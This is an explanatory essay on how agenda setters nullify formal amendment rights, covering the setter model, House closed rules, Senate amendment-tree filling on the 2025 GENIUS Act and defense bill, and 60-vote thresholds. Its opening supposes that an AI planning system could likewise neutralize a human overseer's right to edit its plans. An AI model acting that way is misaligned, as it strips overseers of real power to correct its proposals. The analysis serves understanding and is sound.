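# How Proposers Neutralize Formal Amendment Rights

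## What an amendment right is worth, and what it needs to work

In most legislatures, a government, a committee or a party leader drafts a bill, and members can usually propose changes before they vote on it. The people who control a chamber's procedure can often make this right to amend ineffective as protection against a drafter who asks for too much, without changing the rule that grants it. Leaders of the US Senate and governments in France have done so for decades, by different methods. The same could happen to a person who oversees an AI system and has the right to edit its plans.

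The *proposer* drafts the option and controls how it comes to a decision. The proposer may be a majority leader, a government, or an AI planning system and the company that runs it. The *approver* must accept the option before it takes effect. If the approver refuses, the *status quo* applies, which may mean the existing law, last year's budget or no budget at all. A *take-it-or-leave-it offer* lets the approver choose only between the proposal as drafted and the status quo. A *formal amendment right* is a written or customary right to propose changes before the final decision. Even a chamber with many formal rights may have few *effective amendment rights*, meaning rights whose use can change the final text when enough approvers want the change.

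### The setter model on a line

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) gives the standard account of what a take-it-or-leave-it offer is worth. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind local referendums, where a school superintendent (the agenda "setter") proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. In a note, they allow that legislatures may differ, partly because members have more chances to come up with alternatives. An amendment right is one such chance, so their model gives a convenient way to measure its value.

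Suppose a chamber must decide how much to spend on roads, on a scale from 0 to 100. The status quo is 20, and each member wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The middle member's ideal is 50. She decides any vote between two options because everyone on one side of her shares her preference, and together they make a majority. The proposer's ideal is 90.

Suppose first that nobody can amend. The deciding member's ideal is 50, and she compares the proposal with 20, which is 30 points away. She will accept anything up to 30 points away on the other side, so the proposer asks for 80 and gets it. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, but they say the assumption is unimportant. Without it, the proposer could ask for 79.) She is no better off at 80 than she was at 20, although any proposal between the two would have been better for her.

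Now suppose any member can offer an amendment and get a vote on it, and someone moves to replace 80 with 50. Every member with an ideal below 65 is closer to 50 than to 80. That includes the deciding member and everyone below her, so the amendment passes. No later amendment can beat it. If another member moves 60, for example, everyone below 55 sticks with 50, and they are again a majority. The chamber then compares 50 with 20 and adopts 50. The proposer still prefers this bill to no bill, since 50 is nearer to 90 than 20 is. But the right to amend has moved the outcome 30 points further from the proposer's ideal, so the proposer stands to gain 30 points by making the right useless.

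How much is at stake depends on where the status quo lies:

| Status quo | Result without amendments | Result with a free amendment right | Proposer's gain from blocking amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Without amendments, the result is 100 minus the status quo, capped at 90 because the proposer wants no more than that. The gain shrinks to zero as the status quo approaches 50, because a member who already has what she wants is hard to threaten. With a free amendment right, the result is always 50, whatever the status quo.

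Romer and Rosenthal write that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat." They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one it can get past the voters, and if the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would have preferred a cheaper replacement to the one they approved. They also proposed a test using Oregon's school districts, which could spend up to a legal base without voter approval. That base depended on what each district had spent in 1916. If voters got the budget that the middle voter wanted, the base should make no difference to spending. If school boards were making take-it-or-leave-it offers, districts with a low base should spend more, because their voters faced a worse fallback if they rejected the budget.

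An amendment right has no effect, however, when the proposer wants to keep the status quo. If the status quo is at 70 and the deciding member would like to move to 50 but the proposer would not, the proposer brings no bill and there is nothing to amend.

The model assumes that the question has one dimension, the proposer knows what the members want, and the offer is final. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process", so it matters which results fail when these assumptions are relaxed.

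The proposer's knowledge of the votes matters because a wrong guess leaves the status quo in place. If there is an even chance that the deciding member's ideal is 45, in which case she would reject anything above 70, an offer of 80 would fail half the time, so a careful proposer asks for 70. Doubt about the votes therefore gives the approver some protection, even without amendments.

Finality matters because a chamber would reject 80 if it could count on seeing 60 next week. Romer and Rosenthal first considered a single vote. A year later, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) added uncertain turnout and a proposer who can call several elections in a row. Extra rounds alone do not get the chamber a better proposal, though. In the example above, if everybody knows which round is last, the deciding member knows she will face 80 in that round and has no reason to expect anything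 better before it.

Assuming a single dimension probably understates a proposer's power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the winner of the previous one. Members vote on every proposal but cannot make their own. On a single dimension, their votes still constrain her. With three or more separate issues and enough rounds, she almost always gets her favorite outcome, whatever the initial status quo. If there is money to distribute, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. The result assumes perfect foresight and a known deadline, so it isn't a forecast for a real chamber, but it gives a reason to think that a 30-point gain on one question understates what a proposer can extract from a bill that bundles many questions.

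### Five conditions for an effective right

The number of amendments can mislead in both directions as a measure of what an amendment right is worth. A proposer who expects the chamber to cut 80 down to 50 may draft 50 in the first place, so a fully effective right can produce no amendments. Heavy use doesn't show that the right is effective either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills*, members of the US House submitted about 2,000 amendments to the committee that screens them in the Congress of 2011–12 and more than 8,600 in that of 2023–24. Electronic filing accounts for part of the rise. The committee also kept a larger share from a vote, about 68% of the later batch compared with about 58% under the Republican speakers of the 2010s.

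A better approach is to follow one amendment, the motion to replace 80 with 50, and ask what conditions must hold for it to change the outcome. The list below is provisional and not based on a theorem.

1. A member can offer the amendment. This fails when the procedure leaves no opening for it. In the House, as the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains, members may be limited to the amendments that a committee has listed in advance. In the Senate, the majority leader can occupy every available place for amendments with amendments of his own.

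2. The amendment gets its own vote. Members may be free to draft, file and defend the motion for 50 and still never vote on it. If the only vote is on the whole text at 80, they are back to choosing between 80 and 20. The French government can bring this about with the blocked vote, a single vote on a text that contains only the amendments it has proposed or accepted.

3. The amendment needs no more votes than its supporters can muster. Say that 55 members out of 100 prefer 50 to 80. Under simple majority rule they win. If the motion, or the procedural step that would bring it to a vote, needs 60, they lose, and if it needs everybody's consent, one opponent can stop them. Senators who look for a way around a full set of amendments run into thresholds of this sort.

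4. Supporting the amendment carries no unrelated penalty. Moving from 80 to 50 is worth 30 points to the deciding member. If she also risks something that she values at more than 30 points, such as her party's hold on office, she will let the amendment go, however much she likes it on its merits. Article 49.3 of the French Constitution makes use of this: the text counts as adopted unless the National Assembly votes the government out.

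5. Once adopted, the amendment survives into the final text. A chamber can vote for 50 on Tuesday and find 80 in the version that comes back for the last vote, with 20 as the only alternative. The members have then won a vote and changed nothing. This can happen wherever someone gets to rewrite a text after the amending is over.

Each of the legislative devices examined below defeats one of these five conditions. That is enough, because a right that meets the other four still leaves the chamber at 80. A proposer therefore seldom needs to attack the right itself and can target whichever condition is easiest to break. The third and fourth conditions are matters of degree. A threshold of 60 does not stop an amendment that 70 members want, and a small penalty deters only members who care little about the amendment.

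A proposer can also break a condition for some amendments and not others. Under the blocked vote, for example, a government can accept fifty amendments that tidy up the drafting and leave out the one that moves the text from 80 to 50. The government would look generous on the record, but the value of the amendment right depends on whether members could have passed a change that the proposer did not want.

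### Removing the right by an open vote

Legislatures sometimes remove an amendment right openly, which is different from neutralizing it. The US House of Representatives does this routinely through *special rules*, resolutions that set the terms of debate for a bill and that the House normally adopts before taking up major legislation. *Special Rules in the House of Representatives* (Oleszek, 2024) explains that under a closed rule, no member may offer an amendment on the floor. A structured rule admits only selected amendments, while an open rule admits any that the House's standing rules allow. In its survey of activities for the Congress of 2023–24, the House Rules Committee counted 115 closed rules, 83 structured rules, one "modified open" rule and no open ones. Bloomberg Government found that the committee barred all amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor in 2025,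 and it dates the last fully open rule to 2014.

On the line from 0 to 100, a closed rule produces 80, the same result as a neutralized right. But a special rule binds nobody until a majority of the House votes for it, so members can see what they are about to lose and refuse. In February 2026, the House rejected a rule that would have barred members until July 31 from forcing votes to end President Trump's emergency tariffs. Republican leaders had written that provision into the rule, but three Republicans joined all the Democrats to defeat it, 214 to 217, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The right at stake was a right to force a vote rather than to amend, but the procedure was the same. The Rules Committee met again and reported the rule without the tariff provision.

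Even when leaders win these votes, they may have to make concessions. Roll Call's *These House votes were once routine. Now they’re nail-biters* (2026) describes a rule that passed 214 to 213 after party leaders lobbied members on the floor for more than half an hour. One member said he agreed to vote yes only after the speaker promised him a meeting with a cabinet member about ethanol. The House rejected two rules in 2025, and Republicans broke ranks on 18.

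The vote on a rule is less free than it sounds, because members often face a take-it-or-leave-it offer before the bill itself comes up. In 2023–24 the House Rules Committee combined the terms for 182 bills and resolutions into 67 special orders, so a member who objected to a closed rule for one bill often had to hold up others as well. The tariff provision was attached to the terms for three unrelated bills.

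A majority may also have good reasons to limit its own power to amend. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) derives a case in which a legislature does best under a closed rule, provided that it can commit beforehand to how it will answer each proposal. Real chambers may not be able to make such a commitment, but a majority that adopts a closed rule has at least voted for it. A Senate majority leader can fill the available places for amendments, and a French government can demand a blocked vote, without first getting the chamber's approval.

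## How a Senate majority leader fills the amendment tree

The US Senate has historically put few limits on what its members may try to amend, and no committee decides, bill by bill, which amendments they may offer. The majority leader can still get much the same result as a closed rule by offering amendments himself. Only a limited number of amendments can be pending (formally offered but not yet disposed of) on a bill at once. If the leader's amendments take all the places, nobody else can offer an amendment.

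### A limited number of places

The limit comes from precedents on amending amendments. One senator may offer an amendment to a bill, and another may offer a second-degree amendment, which changes the first. Nobody may amend a second-degree amendment, so the places for amendments can run out.

The official compilation of Senate precedents sets out the possible arrangements of amendments in four charts. Senators call the charts trees because the amendments look like limbs growing from the bill as a trunk (Davis 2015, *Filling the Senate "Amendment Tree"*). The form of the first amendment determines which chart applies. It may insert words, strike words, strike some and insert others, or substitute a whole new text. *Filling the Amendment Tree in the Senate* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) reports that a full tree can hold from 3 to 11 amendments. Once the tree is full, senators cannot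 offer another amendment until a place opens. A place opens if the Senate votes on a pending amendment or tables it (kills it without a direct vote), if the sponsor withdraws it, or if all senators agree to set it aside temporarily.

Senators must offer the amendments in a fixed order, and they generally vote on them in reverse. A higher-precedence amendment can also block places of lower precedence, so a leader may not need to fill every place in the tree.

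In the road-budget example, the member who wants to replace 80 with 50 never gets a vote on her motion, because the amendment tree has no place left for it.

### Going first, and amending one's own amendment

In principle, any senator could fill the tree, but she would need the floor several times in a row, and a colleague could get in between with a real amendment. The majority leader's power to shut out other senators' amendments rests on a custom that goes back at least to the late 1930s. When several senators seek the floor at once, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first, then the minority leader, then the two senators who manage the bill for their parties. Senate Rule XIX gives the majority leader no priority and requires the presiding officer to recognize whichever senator "shall first address him". The Congressional Research Service concludes that the custom makes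 the majority leader the only senator guaranteed to be able to fill the tree.

The leader also has to offer second-degree amendments to his own first-degree amendments, which the Senate does not normally allow. A senator may modify or withdraw his own amendment at will, but Davis explains that he may not offer an amendment to it without unanimous consent. This is reasonable, since he can simply rewrite the text instead. Once the Senate takes "action" on the amendment, which includes ordering a roll-call vote (the "yeas and nays"), he can no longer modify or withdraw it on his own, but he may offer an amendment to it.

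The leader offers an amendment and asks for a roll call on it. If enough colleagues support the request, the presiding officer orders the roll call. The leader then takes the floor again and offers a second-degree amendment to his own amendment, which he can do even if the roll call never takes place.

### The motion to commit, and how the text closes

Even when the tree on a bill is full, a senator may move to commit the bill, or send it to a committee. The motion can include instructions to report the bill back "forthwith" with a particular amendment, in which case the committee does no work on the bill and it returns to the floor at once with the amendment attached. A senator with no place on the tree could therefore put the road budget of 50 into the instructions. The leader prevents this by making the motion himself. The instructions can be amended in two degrees, so he fills those places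 too.

The leader can't move the bill forward either while the amendments are pending. He usually needs cloture, which normally takes 60 votes on legislation. After cloture on a bill, the Senate can spend at most 30 more hours on it. Senators may offer only germane amendments, meaning those closely tied to the bill's subject, and any pending amendments that are not germane fall. If the tree stays full during those hours, senators can't offer germane amendments either.

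Once the Senate adopts a substitute amendment for the whole bill, senators can no longer amend the text. Senate precedents bar a senator from offering an amendment that changes only words the Senate has already amended, and a full substitute replaces all of the bill's text.

A leader can also use the tree selectively. The Congressional Research Service describes leaders who fill the tree, then ask for unanimous consent to set aside a pending amendment only to make room for amendments they like. Leaders can also leave some places open and use their priority in recognition to call up acceptable amendments, including other senators' amendments.

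### The GENIUS Act and the promise of an open floor

In June 2025, Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, filled the tree on the GENIUS Act. The bill set up federal regulation of stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer must redeem for a fixed value, usually a dollar. Thune had first tried to bring it to the floor on May 8. He needed 60 votes, including some from Democrats, for cloture on the motion to proceed, by which the Senate agrees to take up a bill.

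Before the cloture vote, Thune urged senators who wanted further changes to vote yes, because they could discuss them once the bill was on the floor. In remarks published by Senator John Thune's office (2025), he described the process so far as open and saw no reason to change that. The motion failed, 48 to 49, and he then told Democrats that they had thrown away their chance to change the bill. In a speech transcribed in the Congressional Record's *GENIUS Act* (2025), he called the floor the place "where every Senator gets a chance to give his or her input".

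The second attempt succeeded on May 19, by 66 to 32, and two days later the Senate voted 69 to 31 to take up the bill, according to the official bill history on GovInfo (2025). Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, later said that senators had voted to proceed because Thune had promised an open amendment process. Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site, also tied the promise to the May 19 vote. In his May 8 remarks, Thune did not commit to a vote on any particular amendment. Still, he was using the prospect of changes on the floor to ask for votes he needed, and it is hard to see how senators could have made those changes without voting on amendments.

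Senators began to file amendments by the dozen, but filing an amendment does not give it a place on the tree. When Tommy Tuberville, a Republican from Alabama, filed one on June 4, the Congressional Record's *Amendments Submitted and Proposed* (2025) listed it with a notice that it would "lie on the table". To make an amendment pending, a senator has to get the floor and call it up.

Senators called up two amendments before June 9. Thune offered the first on behalf of two Republicans, Pete Ricketts and Cynthia Lummis, to speed up the certification of existing regulatory regimes. Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, attached a second-degree amendment to it. Its official purpose was "to provide a definition", but Bennet described it as a ban on stablecoins issued by the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

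### Filling the tree on June 9

On June 9, Thune began by withdrawing the Ricketts–Lummis amendment. Bennet's amendment fell with it because it no longer had anything to amend. Tuberville had written his June 4 amendment for the same text, so it had nothing to amend either.

Bennet's amendment had only been pending, though he said two days later that the Senate had "accepted" it for "one brief shining moment" (Congressional Record, *GENIUS Act*, 2025). Amending an amendment counts as "action" on it, so if the Senate had adopted Bennet's text, Thune would have lost the right to withdraw the amendment it was attached to.

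The Congressional Record's *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025) shows the rest of the sequence. Thune called up a substitute for the whole bill on behalf of Bill Hagerty, the Tennessee Republican who had introduced the bill. He got a roll-call vote ordered on the substitute and filed for cloture on it. He then offered an amendment to the substitute to make the act take effect 1 day after enactment, got a roll-call vote ordered on that too, and offered a second-degree amendment to change 1 day to 2.

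Next he turned to the bill's original text. The substitute would strike that text, but senators could still amend it until the Senate voted on the substitute. He offered an amendment to the text with a 3-day effective date, then another to change the 3 days to 4. After filing for cloture on the bill itself, he moved to commit it to the Banking Committee with instructions to report it back forthwith with a 5-day effective date. He then offered an amendment to change the instructions to 6 days, and another to change the 6 days to 7. All seven amendments carried the same statement of purpose, "To improve the bill".

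| Place on the tree | Amendment | What it would do | Roll call ordered? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the whole bill | 2307 | Replace the text with the sponsors' latest version | Yes | Senate adopted it, 67–30, June 12 |
| Amendment to the substitute | 2308 | Take effect after 1 day | Yes | Withdrawn June 12 |
| Second-degree amendment to 2308 | 2309 | Change 1 day to 2 | No | Fell with 2308 |
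| Amendment to the bill's original text | 2310 | Take effect after 3 days | Yes | Survived a motion to table, 45–52; withdrawn June 12 |
| Second-degree amendment to 2310 | 2311 | Change 3 days to 4 | No | Fell with 2310 |
| Instructions in the motion to commit | 2312 | Take effect after 5 days | Yes, on the motion | Fell after cloture, June 11 |
| Amendment to the instructions | 2313 | Change 5 days to 6 | Yes | Fell with 2312 |
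| Second-degree amendment to 2313 | 2314 | Change 6 days to 7 | No | Fell with 2313 |

Thune asked for a roll call on every item he was about to amend and on no others. He did not need one on the 2-day, 4-day and 7-day amendments because they could not be amended. This makes it fairly clear that he wanted the right to amend his own text and had no interest in votes on the effective date. The table also shows that a substitute for a whole bill does not use up one of the two degrees of amendment, since Thune called the 2-day amendment "second-degree" even though it sits two steps below the substitute.

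The exercise takes up about two pages of the transcript. The motion to commit is easy to misread. Cowboy State Daily reported that Thune had sent the bill back to committee, but he had only moved to do so, and the Senate never agreed.

### From cloture to passage

On June 11, the Senate voted 68 to 30 to invoke cloture on the substitute. The presiding officer then announced that the motion to commit was dead, according to the Congressional Record (2025). The five amendments on the bill itself stayed in place.

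Later that day, the Senate agreed by unanimous consent on a timetable for the rest. Under the terms in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), Merkley would get a vote on tabling the 3-day amendment and could then object that the bill broke a budget rule. If the Senate waived that objection, all the pending amendments except the substitute would be dropped, and senators would vote on the substitute. Any opponent of the bill could have blocked this agreement. Presumably they accepted it because cloture had more or less settled the outcome and the agreement gave them two recorded votes.

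On June 12, Merkley moved to clear a place for an amendment against what he called crypto corruption by federal officials, including the president and members of Congress. The motion failed, 45 to 52. Every Democrat present voted for it, but only one Republican did, Rand Paul of Kentucky. Merkley then objected that the bill would spend $115 million without paying for it, and the Senate waived the objection, 64 to 33.

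The blocking amendments were then withdrawn, as the timetable provided. Thune could no longer have withdrawn the 1-day and 3-day amendments on his own, because he had asked for roll calls on them, but this gave other senators no opening. The Congressional Record (2025) for that day shows the presiding officer announcing the withdrawals and immediately putting the substitute to a vote. It passed 67 to 30, which closed the text to further amendment. The Senate invoked cloture on the bill, 67 to 27, and passed it on June 17, 68 to 30.

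House members could not amend the bill either, because they had adopted a closed rule for it by 217 to 212. They passed it on July 17 by 308 to 122, and President Trump signed it the next day.

### How many amendments got a vote

Policy Soup's *S. 1582 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page that compiles the official records, lists 130 Senate amendments to the bill. Senators called up only ten: the eight that Thune offered on June 9, the Ricketts–Lummis amendment and Bennet's. The other 120 were filed but never called up. The Senate voted on whether to adopt only one of the 130, the substitute. The only other roll call on an amendment was on Merkley's attempt to table the 3-day effective date.

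The figure of 120 probably overstates how many changes senators seriously hoped to make. Filing is easy, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, filed 28 amendments on June 9 alone. Judging by their numbering, 41 of the 120 were filed after Thune had prepared his blocking amendments, when a vote on them was already unlikely. But senators had filed the other 79 by June 5. Republicans filed 30 of the 120, so the amendments did not all come from opponents of the bill or from the minority party.

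### What the senators gave up

Warren told the Senate on June 11 that Thune had spent weeks promising votes on amendments and had now broken his word. Her speech, in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2025), lists blocked amendments. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wanted to deal with technology companies that issue their own currencies. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, was worried about deposits draining out of community banks. Warren urged Democrats to refuse cloture until they got votes on amendments.

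In the Congressional Record's *GENIUS Act*, Merkley says he understood that Thune had reversed himself because Thune disliked an amendment from a fellow Republican. Merkley did not name the amendment, and Cowboy State Daily reported that Thune had not said which amendments troubled him, if any. The two obvious candidates are a proposal by Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, to add new rules for credit card networks and Hawley's proposal to cap credit card interest at 10%. Credit unions lobbied hard against both, and Cornerstone League celebrated their exclusion in *Senate Passes GENIUS Act Without ‘Poison Pill’ Amendments* (2025). A poison pill is an amendment that would make a bill lose the support it needs to pass. If either proposal could have won a majority and then caused the bill to fail, Thune had a reason to keep all amendments off the floor, but this remains a guess.

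Thune had defended the process on May 8. He said the Banking Committee had considered 40 amendments in a three-hour meeting and approved the bill 18 to 6, with five Democrats in favor. The sponsors had since negotiated with both parties and were on their sixth version, he said, with many of the changes made to satisfy Democrats. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who co-wrote the substitute, went further on June 11. She said that a list of all the changes would fill volumes and that she had never seen "a more generous bipartisan process" since joining the Senate in 2009.

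This is a serious answer to the claim that other senators had no influence on the text. The sponsors needed Democratic votes, so Democrats could bargain for changes. But bargained changes need the sponsors' agreement, whereas a floor amendment needs only a majority. The committee meeting was also a poor substitute for the floor because only 24 senators voted there. On May 8, Thune cited the committee's work and the six versions to argue for keeping the process open.

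The roll calls suggest who could have held out for more. Eighteen Democrats voted for cloture on June 11. The motion had eight votes to spare, so nine of them together could have stopped it. The next day, 16 of the 18 voted with Merkley to clear a place on the tree (the other two were absent), and then for the substitute. The 16 included Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, whom Warren had listed among the sponsors of blocked amendments.

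Members who want a change but prefer the bill as drafted to no bill would vote this way. Gillibrand had called the existing market a "Wild West", and in Romer and Rosenthal's model a proposer can get more from people who think that badly of the status quo. A less flattering reading is that some of these Democrats may not have cared much about the amendments. Cloture had already succeeded by June 12, so a vote to open the tree had no downside for them.

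The tabling vote also suggests that a leader depends partly on the majority's support to keep the tree filled. Thune filled it without asking permission, but three days later the Senate could have removed one of his amendments by a simple majority and chose not to. Even with the three absent Democrats, Merkley's side would have had only 48 votes. Even Hawley, who opposed both cloture and the substitute and had his own amendments shut out, voted to keep the 3-day amendment.

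None of this shows whether a majority supported Merkley's proposal or any of the other 119. Senators had voted on whether to free a place on the tree, and a Republican could support Thune on that question while liking the amendment that would have filled the place. Merkley also complained that voters were entitled to know where their senators stood on limiting the president's crypto business or protecting people from scams, and that they had no way to find out without votes on the amendments.

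## What senators can do once the tree is full

Senators can reopen a full tree, or get around it, without changing any rule. Some methods need only a simple majority, but that majority must be willing to vote against the leader on procedure. Others need 60 votes, two-thirds of the senators voting, or the agreement of every senator.

### Forcing the leader to make room

The simplest route is a motion to table one of the leader's amendments, which Merkley tried on the GENIUS Act. Madonna and Kosar explain in *Could the Modern Senate Manage an Open-Amendment Process?* that senators can't debate this motion and a simple majority decides it. A majority that wants the road budget of 50 can therefore remove one of the leader's amendments to make room for it.

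Clearing a place on the tree doesn't guarantee a vote on the budget. The leader can use his priority in recognition to fill the place with another blocking amendment. If the sponsor gets her amendment pending, her opponents can debate it indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Amending Process in the Senate* (2015) lists three ways to end the debate: tabling the amendment, limiting time by unanimous consent, or invoking cloture. Cloture on the bill itself would also limit debate, but it rules out amendments that aren't germane.

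A senator can also offer her amendment even though the tree is full. The presiding officer will rule it out of order, and she can appeal to the full Senate, where a simple majority decides. Wallner, in *The Senate Amendment Process*, favors this tactic because the Senate's written rules permit it and only precedents forbid it. The vote would also put senators on record on a question closely tied to the amendment. Alternatively, her allies can filibuster the appeal and hold up floor business until the leader negotiates. Winning the appeal is difficult because she needs votes from the majority party to overturn a precedent that its own leader relies on.

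Wallner and Kosar's *R Sheet on forcing votes* suggests turning the proposal into a separate bill and moving to take that up. This avoids the tree, but opponents can filibuster the motion, and the proposal is no longer attached to a bill that others want to pass. A motion to suspend the rules is harder still because it needs a day's written notice and two-thirds of those voting, so it is little use to a senator who can't find 60 votes.

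Defeating cloture takes fewer senators. The leader usually needs cloture to reach a final vote, so 41 senators who refuse it can hold up the bill until he allows amendments. They may end up with no bill, though, and the leader will refuse to give in if he thinks they want the bill more than they want the amendment.

Even one senator can delay a bill by withholding consent. In June 2015, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell barred amendments to the USA Freedom Act, a surveillance bill. Rand Paul refused to let the Senate hold an early cloture vote unless it also voted on amendments. Parts of the Patriot Act lapsed for a day, but the bill still passed.

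The need for cloture also limits what a leader can pass. In the road-budget example, suppose the forty-first member, counting up from the lowest ideal, wants 40. A bill can't get 60 votes without hers, and since the status quo is 20, she will accept nothing above 60. The leader therefore can't get 80, even by filling the tree. But by blocking amendments, he can keep the result at 60 when a majority would have cut it to 50.

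### What a senator pays for consent

Senators more often ask for unanimous consent to set the pending amendments aside. The leader can refuse or set conditions for agreeing, usually that the senator's amendment will need 60 votes to pass.

Legislative Procedure's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* traces the first documented agreement of this kind to the Congress of 1991–92. The practice was fairly uncommon until 2005–08, when majority leaders Bill Frist, a Republican, and Harry Reid, a Democrat, began to use it more often, and it is now routine.

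A senator may accept these terms because the alternative is no vote. A losing vote still lets her show her constituents where she stands and put her opponents on record. The leader gives up little, since the amendment will probably fail. Wallner adds that these agreements make the process look open and that majority-party senators who oppose the amendment have no reason to object.

If the road budget bill itself needs only a simple majority, the offer is still 80. The sponsor gets a vote on cutting it to 50, but the threshold for her amendment is 60 votes. The sixtieth member, counting up from the lowest ideal, wants 70. He votes no because 50 is 20 points from his ideal and 80 is only 10. The amendment fails even though a majority supports it and the deciding member of that majority would have been 30 points better off.

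The sponsor would do better to ask for less. Every member with an ideal below 70.5 prefers 61 to 80, so an amendment to 61 would get the 60 votes it needs. The proposer would then keep 11 of the 30 points at stake. But the sponsor has to know the lowest figure the sixtieth member will accept, and the agreement may cover only one version of her amendment.

A reasonable argument for the threshold is that opponents of an amendment could filibuster it anyway, so a 60-vote agreement reaches the same result in less time. Wallner thinks this argument is a pretext, and the two methods do require different amounts of effort from an amendment's opponents.

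A real filibuster of an amendment holds up the whole bill, so opponents of the amendment who want the bill to pass may let the amendment come to a vote. A 60-vote agreement gives them the protection of a filibuster without delaying the bill.

### How often leaders fill the tree

Published counts of filled trees use different counting rules, and some come from the leaders' opponents. Senator Tom Coburn, a Republican, asked the Congressional Research Service for a memo on Reid, and his office publicized the result in 2011. The National Law Review gave a later figure while Reid was still leader, and Senate Democrats made a similar charge against McConnell.

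| Leader | Filled trees | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders before Reid | Fewer than half of Reid's total | Not stated | National Law Review |
| Reid, up to 2011 | 41, then 42 | Full or partly full trees that limited amendments, whether by Reid or his designee | Sen. Coburn's office |
| Reid, later count | Over 85 | Not stated | National Law Review |
| McConnell, up to the Congress of 2019–20 | More than all other Republican leaders combined | Not stated | Senate Democrats |
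| Thune, 2025 | At least 2 | Trees filled on the GENIUS Act and the annual defense bill | Congressional Record |

These figures can't be compared as a series. The figure for Thune is a minimum for the present Congress, based on two bills, so it can't show whether he fills trees more or less often than Reid did. Sources also disagree about when the tactic began. Wallner finds no use of it before 1991, while Madonna and Kosar report that most accounts credit Robert Byrd, who last led the Senate in the 1980s, with starting it.

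Any such count also misses cases where the threat of filling the tree was enough to limit amendments. In 2015, McConnell left the tree open on a Medicare bill, and senators agreed to consider only six amendments. Madonna and Kosar have little doubt that the possibility of a full tree influenced that agreement.

Reid may have filled more trees than his successor, McConnell, but senators offered more amendments under Reid. According to the Washington Examiner's *McConnell maintains firm grip despite pledging to restore the Senate*, they offered an average of 1,143 per Congress under Reid and 827 under McConnell. Excluding budget measures, on which the leader can't block amendments, the average under McConnell was about half of Reid's.

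### The 2025 defense bill

Republicans had often criticized Democrats for filling the tree, and Thune tried to avoid it in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Senate tables Schumer’s motion for a vote on Epstein files*. He had already filled it for the GENIUS Act, but he left places open when the Senate took up the annual defense bill in September.

On September 10, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer used one of them for an amendment that would have given the attorney general 30 days to publish the Justice Department's unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Schumer also filed for cloture on the amendment, which any senator can do with 16 signatures. Minority leaders rarely do this, partly because the tree is usually full.

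Thune called the move a political stunt and moved to table the amendment. The Senate agreed, 51 to 49, with Hawley and Paul the only Republicans to vote against tabling. Thune then filled the tree with effective dates from 1 to 6 days. The Congressional Record shows that, unlike in June, he attached the 1-day date to an amendment by Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. He didn't need to order a roll call first because the amendment wasn't his own.

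The tree may have been less open than it looked. Ernst's amendment, which asked for a study of casualty assistance, was already pending to a substitute for the whole bill. Wallner calls such an amendment a "blocker" because it can keep other senators from amending the substitute directly while leaving places open on the original text. If senators adopt the substitute, it replaces the original text, including any amendments they made to it.

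The clerk announced Schumer's amendment as a change to the substitute, but the Congressional Record's Daily Digest lists it as a change to the original text. If the Digest is right, the Senate could have adopted the amendment and then erased it by adopting the substitute. Either way, the open place on the tree let Schumer force 100 senators to take a public position within a day, which a full tree would have prevented.

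The bill then stalled for a month. On October 9, the leaders reached an agreement on amendments, and the Senate passed the bill that night, 77 to 20, as Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025) reports. Thune's blocking amendments were removed the same day.

Individual senators had also used their power to object. The Washington Examiner's *Senate defies shutdown gridlock to pass annual defense bill* reports that Ruben Gallego of Arizona dropped a demand about military funeral honors for Ashli Babbitt, whom police shot during the Capitol riot. Maria Cantwell of Washington objected to new limits on investment in China but let the bill proceed on the understanding that negotiators could address her concerns later.

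The U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025) lists what senators got in return. They adopted more than 50 amendments by voice vote, including a repeal of the authorizations for war in Iraq. Eight other amendments went to a roll call with a 60-vote threshold, and all eight failed. Six of these would have failed under simple majority rule too. The other two had majorities:

- Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, wanted the president to appoint, and the Senate to confirm, the inspector general who oversees the Federal Reserve and the federal consumer finance bureau. He won 53 to 43.
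- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, wanted a review of how the government adjusts federal pay for local conditions. He won 51 to 46.

The agreement set the same 60-vote threshold for the bill, which cleared it easily. Senators could also drop the requirement when nobody objected. According to the Congressional Record, they did so for an amendment by Ted Cruz of Texas and adopted it by voice vote.

### The ballroom amendment and thresholds set by law

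Some 60-vote thresholds are set by law rather than by a bargain with the leader. In June 2026, Republicans brought up a bill of about $70 billion, mostly for immigration enforcement, under *budget reconciliation*. The law limits debate under this procedure, so a bill can pass by simple majority without cloture. Senators are also entitled to votes on amendments or on procedural objections to them. However, the Congressional Budget Act restricts what the bill and its amendments may contain, and waiving those restrictions takes 60 votes.

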